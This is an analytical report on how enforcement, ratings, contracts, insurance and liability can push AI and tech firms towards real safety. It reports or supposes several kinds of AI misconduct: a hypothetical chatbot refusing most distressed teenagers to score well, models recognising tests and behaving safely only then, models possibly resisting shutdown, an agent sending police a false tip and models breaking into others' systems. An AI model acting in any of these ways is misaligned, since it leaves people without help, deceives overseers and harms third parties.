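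An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance for five years. Meta pays the auditor but must choose it jointly with a committee of six attorneys general. The auditor can see raw data and internal messages, must approve Meta's plans for fixing serious gaps, and will publish a summary of each yearly report. These terms avoid some weaknesses of an audit in which the company picks the auditor and controls its access, though the first public summary wasn't due for more than a year after the settlement.

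The judgment also bans Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features for teenagers, but PPC Land reports that the audit doesn't cover this ban. Enforcing the ban requires a majority of the committee and 30 days' notice to Meta. The auditor may therefore find that a feature doesn't work but have no duty to check what Meta has told parents about it.

New Mexico didn't join the settlement, because it had already taken Meta to trial and won. According to Gioino (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, New Mexico's protections include a ban on romantic or sexualised conversations between Meta's chatbots and minors, which the national agreement lacks. But the New Mexico order, as Swift (2026) points out, has no independent auditor, so the other states have a better way of finding out whether Meta follows their rules.

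### Tesla changes a name

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading drivers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", because the cars needed constant human supervision. The department could suspend Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing was deceptive, but gave the company time to correct the marketing before a 30-day suspension of sales would begin. Tesla replied that no customer had come forward to complain.

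Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". In February 2026 the department announced that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and could keep selling cars. Tesla had also stopped offering Autopilot as a standard feature on new cars in North America, so the product range changed as well as the name. But neither step made the software in existing cars safer. The department confirmed a change in wording, which was reasonable because it had challenged the wording. An accurate name might prevent crashes if drivers pay more attention, but someone would have to measure that.

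The federal road safety agency focused on the car itself. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles over concerns that Autopilot didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive. The company disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent out a software update with more warnings. Four months later, after more crashes involving updated cars, the agency began investigating whether the fix was adequate. It noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it. A software recall can reach millions of products quickly, but installing an update doesn't prove that it works. The agency found reasons to doubt this one because it kept collecting crash reports.

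### Rite Aid has to delete its models

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to test the system's accuracy and that the system wrongly flagged customers, particularly women and people of colour. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

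The FTC used its power over unfair practices and also accused Rite Aid of breaking an earlier order on data security. The settlement banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations and said it had ended the programme, which it called a pilot, more than three years earlier.

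The order therefore couldn't have caused Rite Aid to switch the system off. It stopped the company from switching the system back on or reusing what it had built, until Rite Aid went out of business in 2025.

### What the timing can prove

A company that changes its product after a lawsuit may have already planned the change or may be responding to bad publicity. The evidence that enforcement caused the change is stronger when the company has to meet conditions to keep operating. The Garante told OpenAI what it had to do to bring ChatGPT back in Italy, and OpenAI added an age screen there. Tesla dropped a name it had defended for years when it stood to lose a month of sales in California.

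OpenAI's parental controls are harder to attribute. The San Francisco Standard reported that the company announced them on a Tuesday and that the attorneys general sent their letter that Thursday, so the letter can't have caused the announcement. But the two officials had been reviewing the restructuring for months, and they met OpenAI's lawyers the same week. The Raine family had sued days before, and the case was drawing heavy press coverage. Bonta said the restructuring gave OpenAI an extra incentive. OpenAI says it worked with both attorneys general and outside experts, and that this informed its approach. The combined pressure probably sped up the controls, but the dates can't show how much each part contributed. They show even less about the teen version, which came a year later.

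Meta settled about a week into a trial that could have lasted until October. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, calling this "proof that the prospect of paying real money works". The trial probably hastened the deal, but the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years. Meta (2026) describes the agreement as an extension of its own work, such as the special accounts for teenagers it introduced in 2024. But it introduced those accounts a year after the states sued, so they too may have been partly a response to the lawsuit.

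### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Example | First result | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of service | ChatGPT in Italy | New notices and controls in four weeks | The notices existed; children could evade the age screen |
| Suspension and investigations | Grok | New limits in four days | Fewer images on X, but continued failures in the chatbot |
| Fine with a stronger order | Facebook, 2019 | New privacy management | An assessor still found gaps |
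| Injunction with an auditor | Meta, 2026 | Product changes due by February 2027 | Nothing yet |
| Threat to a licence | Tesla's "Autopilot" name | New marketing after more than three years | New wording |
| Recall | Tesla's Autopilot software | An update for two million cars | The regulator doubted that the fix was adequate |
| Ban and deletion | Rite Aid | A bar on restarting the system | The system was already off |

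None of these remedies produced a clearly verified fix for the whole problem. Volkswagen's came closer, because regulators could measure a repaired car's emissions before approving the repair. No equally simple measurement exists for how a chatbot behaves towards a distressed teenager, though repeated tests can still show whether particular safeguards work.

A fine alone lets the company decide what to fix. Meta's guaranteed payments to the states average about $1.17 billion a year, not counting two smaller one-off sums. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta earned that much from advertising in less than two days. The advocacy group Fairplay told Gioino that the penalties weren't large enough to change how Meta targets young people. If Fairplay is right, the product rules will matter more than the money.

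Deletion takes away what a company gained from data it shouldn't have used, and could be very expensive for a developer that had to retrain a large model. But it does little about a false safety claim, since the developer can repeat the claim about its next model. Deletion can also interfere with a safeguard. Meta needs some data about under-13s to train a model that detects them, and the states gave up certain privacy claims so it could use this data, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*. The agreement doesn't let Meta use the data for advertising.

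An injunction needs specific wording and a way to check compliance. An order to "provide parental alerts" would allow alerts that arrive three days late, whereas a tester could measure compliance with an order to "alert a linked parent within an hour". For urgent dangers, a regulator could suspend the risky feature and restore it only after an outside team had repeated the tests that exposed the fault and run new ones the company hadn't seen. To check parental alerts, the team could link accounts a day in advance and hold 60 different conversations that ought to trigger one. If all 60 alerts arrived on time, the regulator could be about 95% confident that the system would miss fewer than one in 20 conversations of that kind.

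## How real safety can be made to pay

Penalties make false safety claims more expensive, but developers would also work harder on safety if the work made them money. Safety work is profitable when the extra profit from sales, the savings on insurance and capital, and the avoided liability together exceed its cost.

Suppose the hypothetical developer with a $40 billion turnover is considering a safety programme that costs $200 million a year. The figures below are invented.

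| Benefit | Assumption | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.5% more revenue, half of it profit | $100 million |
| Insurance | Lower premiums | $10 million |
| Capital | Interest on $20 billion of debt falls by 0.1 percentage points | $20 million |
| Liability | The yearly chance of a $2 billion judgment falls from 8% to 4% | $80 million |

The programme brings in $210 million, which just covers its cost. But a rival that falsely claimed to run one could collect $130 million of that for almost nothing if its customers, insurers and lenders believed it. Only the other $80 million depends on causing less harm. Markets therefore reward real safety only when these groups can tell it from a false claim.

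### Grades in restaurant windows

Diners can't see the kitchen, so they have much the same problem as AI customers. Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without making them show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window.

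In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie used the rule requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades as a natural experiment. Cities within the county adopted the rule at different times, which helped separate its effect from other trends. Jin and Leslie matched inspections from 1996 to 1998 with the sales tax records of 13,544 restaurants. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. The grades also raised inspection scores by about 5%.

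Scores could have risen because inspectors became more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions. They estimated that the grades cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. This estimate was probably wrong, although officials elsewhere often cited it when they proposed grades of their own. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using 26 years of hospital data instead of the original five. Southern California had suffered one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks shortly before the grades began, and illness was already falling. When Ho and his colleagues applied the original method to nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

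Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles did fall compared with central and northern California. They conceded that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants there too. The outbreak is a simpler explanation, though theirs is possible because chains operate in several counties. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. The grades therefore seem to have changed where people ate, but there is little good evidence that they made anyone healthier. An AI rating could likewise shift sales and improve test scores without preventing much harm.

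How prominently a rating appears also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores online cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. Adding a "hygiene alert" to the worst restaurants' pages cut purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one. A developer's test results would probably affect more purchases if they appeared beside the price rather than on page 150 of a system card.

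Reputation can give businesses some of the same incentive as a grade, but it is weaker where customers don't return or where several businesses share a name. Jin and Leslie wrote in the magazine Choices that restaurant hygiene tended to be worse in tourist areas, and worse in franchised restaurants than in chain-owned ones. A small company that builds a chatbot on a well-known developer's model could similarly benefit from the developer's name while neglecting its own safeguards.

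### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

Leslie warned that grading might not work as well in other industries as it had for restaurants. A health plan, for example, might change its behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were poor (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Something similar had already happened in heart surgery.

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart bypass patients for each hospital, and later for each surgeon. They adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see risks that don't appear in the data. Surgeons could therefore improve their published scores by turning away the riskiest patients.

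Studies that looked only at patients who had the operation would miss this, because the people the surgeons turned away weren't in the data. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) instead followed elderly American heart attack patients, whether or not they later had surgery, so hospitals couldn't affect who was in the data by turning patients away. The study compared the two states with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994.

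After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% less ill, judging by how much hospital care they had needed the year before, although heart attack patients as a whole had not become healthier. Surgeons performed more bypass operations, but all of the increase was among healthier patients. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point, from 5.5%.

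The report cards had some benefits, since more of the sickest heart attack patients reached teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. They didn't study whether hospitals improved over a longer period.

AI developers could avoid difficult cases too. Suppose two chatbots each receive messages from 1,000 distressed teenagers. The first refuses to discuss the problem with 900 of them and gives harmful answers to 5 of the other 100. The second answers all 1,000 and gives harmful answers to 20. A rating that counted harmful answers would make the first chatbot look four times safer, although it gives harmful answers to 5% of the teenagers it responds to, compared with 2% for the second. The first chatbot also leaves 900 teenagers without help.

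### Cars built for the test

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, crashes new cars and publishes ratings. In 2012 it added a test in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. At first only about 10% of tested vehicles earned a "good" rating. Carmakers then redesigned dozens of models, and most of these did well.

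The institute then tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good ratings for protecting the driver. Only one protected the front passenger equally well, as IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports. Three were rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst performer, a Toyota RAV4, the barrier pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side. Some of the cars looked the same on both sides, so an inspector working from a drawing might have missed the difference.

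Carmakers hadn't necessarily been dishonest. The institute had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that was faster, and cars often carry only a driver. But buyers could easily have assumed that a good rating covered both front seats.

The institute added a passenger-side test in 2017, and by 2023 nearly every vehicle it tested earned a good rating on both sides. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), drivers of cars rated good on the driver-side test were 12% less likely to die in a real frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor, after adjusting for the type and weight of the car and for who was driving.

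IIHS (2026) estimates that improvements carmakers made in response to its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. The institute has an interest in reporting a large number, and its calculation attributes the whole rise in good ratings to the tests, although carmakers would probably have made some improvements anyway. Even if the true figure is half that, the programme was cheap for the lives it saved, since insurers gave the institute $600 million over those years.

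### What an AI rating should measure

A developer or its assessor has at least three ways to improve a rating without improving safety. The restaurant example in the last row of the table comes from the Transparency Policy Project, which describes research on grade inflation in San Diego.

| What went wrong | Equivalent in AI | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons turned away risky patients | A model refuses anything difficult | Fix the mix of easy and hard cases, and count unhelpful refusals as failures |
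| Carmakers strengthened the side that testers crashed | A developer trains its model for the published test | Keep some tests secret, and vary the language, length and setting |
| Inspectors gave generous grades | An assessor passes nearly everyone | Have a second team repeat a random sample |

The rating should also show how often the model recognised the tests and whether that changed its behaviour, because varying a test won't expose a model that recognises each version and behaves safely only while being tested. The rating should score safeguards separately from general ability, or the biggest model will tend to get the best rating.

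Most importantly, somebody should compare the ratings with what happens in real use, as the institute did with road deaths. If highly rated models cause as many incidents per million tasks as poorly rated ones, the rating is useless to buyers. The Future of Life Institute's grades haven't passed such a check, which would be hard to run with only nine companies and few incidents that outsiders can count.

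### What large buyers can demand

A hospital group spending millions can negotiate with OpenAI in a way that a parent choosing a chatbot can't. The contract needs specific terms, because even a careless developer could sign one that only required "a responsible approach to AI". It could name the model version, the tests the version must pass and the highest acceptable failure rate. It could require the developer to report incidents within a day and repeat the tests after each update. It could also let the hospital send its own testers and cancel without a fee if the results are bad.

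Governments can do this on a much larger scale. Since 2011, the US government's FedRAMP programme has required cloud companies to undergo a security assessment before federal agencies rely on them. A company that improves its security to win federal contracts will often give other customers the same protection. The cloud company generally hires the assessor, which creates the usual conflict of interest, but the government can reject the result.

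Federal contracts also make lying riskier. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Employees who bring such a case can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. On a recovery of $100 million, that is at least $15 million, compared with the nearly $2 million in shares that Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement. An agency could use this law to enforce safety commitments by making a specific safety test a condition of payment.

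Large buyers won't always want more safeguards, though. They can also use their bargaining power to remove limits they find inconvenient.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides later disagreed because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

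After the talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 under two laws. This went much further than cancelling a contract, because it also restricted other defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

Anthropic says the government punished it for its views and for refusing the military's demands. A federal judge in California largely agreed in August. The judge found that one of the designations violated the law it was issued under and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

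The Pentagon says it was worried that Claude would be unreliable. Its evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found the Pentagon's concern reasonable and held that the law didn't require Anthropic to have had bad intentions, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

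The court also relied on Anthropic's ability to influence Claude through training and updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment, and that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals. Almost any AI supplier trains its own models and can offer updates, so this part of the court's reasoning could apply to Anthropic's rivals.

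Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that without a reversal, American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations supported the request. They said the Pentagon had announced its decision four days before the formal determination and found its reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The designation stands for now, and the government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

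The Pentagon reasonably says that a commander needs to know in advance what a tool will do. It could have met that need by buying from someone else, or by writing Anthropic's two limits into the contract so that everyone knew them. It's harder to see why it needed to restrict what contractors use. The former officials warned that no company can keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

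The case shows that keeping a commitment can cost a developer business. It doesn't show that governments dislike safety in general, because the two sides were arguing about permitted uses, not about whether Anthropic's safeguards worked. In Spence's terms, the lost business made Anthropic's two limits an unusually informative signal, since a developer that didn't care about them would have dropped them. The contract was small for Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The lost work with contractors could cost it much more, and a smaller developer might not have been able to afford to refuse.

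### Insurance

An insurer that pays for a developer's accidents has good reason to find out how careful the developer is. If careful developers have a 1% chance each year of a $500 million claim and careless ones have a 3% chance, the insurer expects to pay $5 million a year for a careful developer and $15 million for a careless one. It can charge the careful developer up to $10 million a year less, but only if it can tell the two apart.

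Car insurers learned to price risk from millions of crashes. AI insurers have few past claims to learn from, and models change so quickly that last year's claims may be a poor guide to this year's risks. A flaw in one model can also affect thousands of businesses in an afternoon, whereas thousands of drivers rarely crash on the same day for the same reason.

Some insurers have responded by refusing to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An insurer that adds one to a business's general liability policy can refuse to pay for injuries or damage that the technology causes. The exclusions don't reward safety, because careful businesses lose their cover along with careless ones. They could still help indirectly if businesses that now bear the losses themselves start asking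 developers for better evidence of safety.

Other companies tie insurance to certification. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, published a standard for AI agents in 2025 and offers insurance for those that pass its tests. The idea is promising because an insurer loses money on claims if a certificate is too lenient, whereas an auditor may gain a loyal client by being lenient. But this works only if the organisation that awards the certificate also bears some of the losses. A discount on premiums for certified agents would be better evidence than the certificate, since it shows how much money an insurer will bet on the test.

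### Strict liability

In autumn 2026, strict liability gained support as a way to make developers take safety seriously. In *Strict liability is gaining traction*, Kahn (2026) links this to a series of incidents. In one, an Anthropic agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Anthropic told the authorities only months later. Kahn compares strict liability to the rule for tiger owners, who in many places are responsible for anyone their tiger hurts, whatever precautions they took.

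Strict liability would make performative commitments much less useful in court. A developer accused of negligence can show a judge its safety framework, test reports and committee minutes to argue that it took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for an accident even if it had followed its framework perfectly, so these documents would help it only if they helped prevent accidents. That would give it a reason to shift effort from writing impressive documents to making the system safe.

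Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers. The most serious obstacle to making it work is that a developer can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company with $5 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company expects to pay only $50 million, so it has far too little reason to prevent the disaster. The state could require it to carry more insurance, though insurers may refuse to sell that much. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused their injury, which is difficult when a person made the final decision.

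Strict liability could threaten open-source AI because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model once anyone can download it. A developer that had to pay for harm that strangers caused with modified copies might stop publishing models. Supporters of strict liability could reply that the rule should have this effect when a model is dangerous, but it would also discourage developers from publishing useful models that carry a small risk. Lawmakers could limit strict liability to the most capable models or the most severe harms.

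If an AI developer had to pay for accidents in a medical app that another company built on its model, it might prefer to build the app itself and control every safeguard. Patients might be safer, but fewer companies would compete to serve them. The law could instead divide the damages according to who controlled the part that failed, though this would mean longer arguments in court.

### Safe harbours

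A safe harbour gives a company legal protection if it meets a defined standard. This could make safety pay even for a developer whose customers don't care about safety. If certification under that standard cut a developer's yearly chance of a $2 billion judgment by two percentage points, it would be worth $40 million a year.

At least one enacted AI law contains a limited safe harbour. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation in certain ways, such as by attacking its own system to find weaknesses. An internal review also counts if the company substantially follows a recognised risk framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. This sensibly rewards companies for looking for problems. But the act mostly covers AI built or used for a harmful purpose, such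 as encouraging people to hurt themselves. The defence also doesn't protect a developer from an injured person's lawsuit under other laws.

California's SB 53 offers no comparable protection. Its good-faith exception excuses some mistaken statements, but a developer that publishes and follows its framework can still face a negligence claim after an accident. Withholding immunity is wise while developers write their own standards, because a developer could otherwise gain it by writing a framework that is easy to follow.

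A safe harbour would be more useful if a developer had to pass tests it didn't choose and lost the protection when it hid an incident. It could also reduce penalties instead of removing liability, so that victims still received compensation. For example, a developer that reported an escape within a day might owe full damages but no fine.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in its filing, called an S-1. They take up 38 pages in the filing from SpaceX, which owns the maker of Grok, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts about 70,000 words in Anthropic's risk section, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's.

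Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also says models might resist being shut down, and that it may not have time to evaluate new models properly if they improve too quickly. Anthropic admits it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it says people could get around them or staff could accidentally switch them off. Anthropic also lists the Pentagon and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

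A long list of risks in a company's S-1 filing is weak evidence of care, because companies write such lists partly to protect themselves in case shareholders later say they weren't warned. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

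Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models caused no harm. This supports Akerlof's argument about shared reputations. If the warning is right, rivals bear part of the harm from a careless developer's accidents, and a developer can't fully protect its investors by being careful.

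The filing makes false statements more dangerous for Anthropic, because people who buy shares in a public offering can generally sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration document without proving that it knew the statement was false. Companies also can't safely describe a risk as hypothetical if it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a case accusing Facebook of describing the misuse of its users' data this way. Anthropic has reduced the danger of a similar claim by citing its recent cybersecurity incidents in the filing.

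Investors could in principle punish carelessness more severely than any regulator. Anthropic's expected value is more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News. A 1% fall would cost shareholders $10 billion, over eight times the $1.2 billion fine in the earlier example. But shareholders may not be able to demand changes. Mowshowitz says a special class of shares will leave Anthropic's founders largely in control.

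It's also difficult to tell when a safety incident has moved a share price. In late October 2026, technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in value in a week, according to the National Law Review, but over fears that AI spending wouldn't pay off rather than over a safety incident. To find an incident's effect, a researcher would have to compare the developer's shares with those of similar companies in the hours after the news. Even then, a fall might reflect the expected cost of lawsuits rather than a preference for safer products.

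### Do AI buyers reward safety?

There is good evidence that diners responded to hygiene grades, but the claim that AI customers respond to safety in the same way rests mostly on assertion. Anthropic tells investors that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and its results. This is plausible, but companies have to warn investors about possible harms, and the warning doesn't measure how many customers would leave.

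Anthropic's sales don't show whether customers will pay for safety. The company presents itself as unusually careful and has grown very quickly, but it also sells some of the best coding models, and its revenue figures don't separate businesses that bought Claude for its code from those that bought it for its safeguards. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when it disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. He thinks growth is probably picking up again in the fourth. The incidents may have contributed to the slowdown, but the timing alone can't show that they did.

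A cloud company that sells several developers' models could test whether safety ratings affect sales. It could show a random half of its visitors an independent safety rating beside each model's price, and the other half only the price. Suppose 5% of visitors normally buy a particular model, and a good rating raises that to 5.25%. Sales would rise by a twentieth, about as much as an A for hygiene raised a Los Angeles restaurant's sales. The company would need roughly 120,000 visitors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should count business customers separately, because one large contract could be worth more than thousands of small ones.
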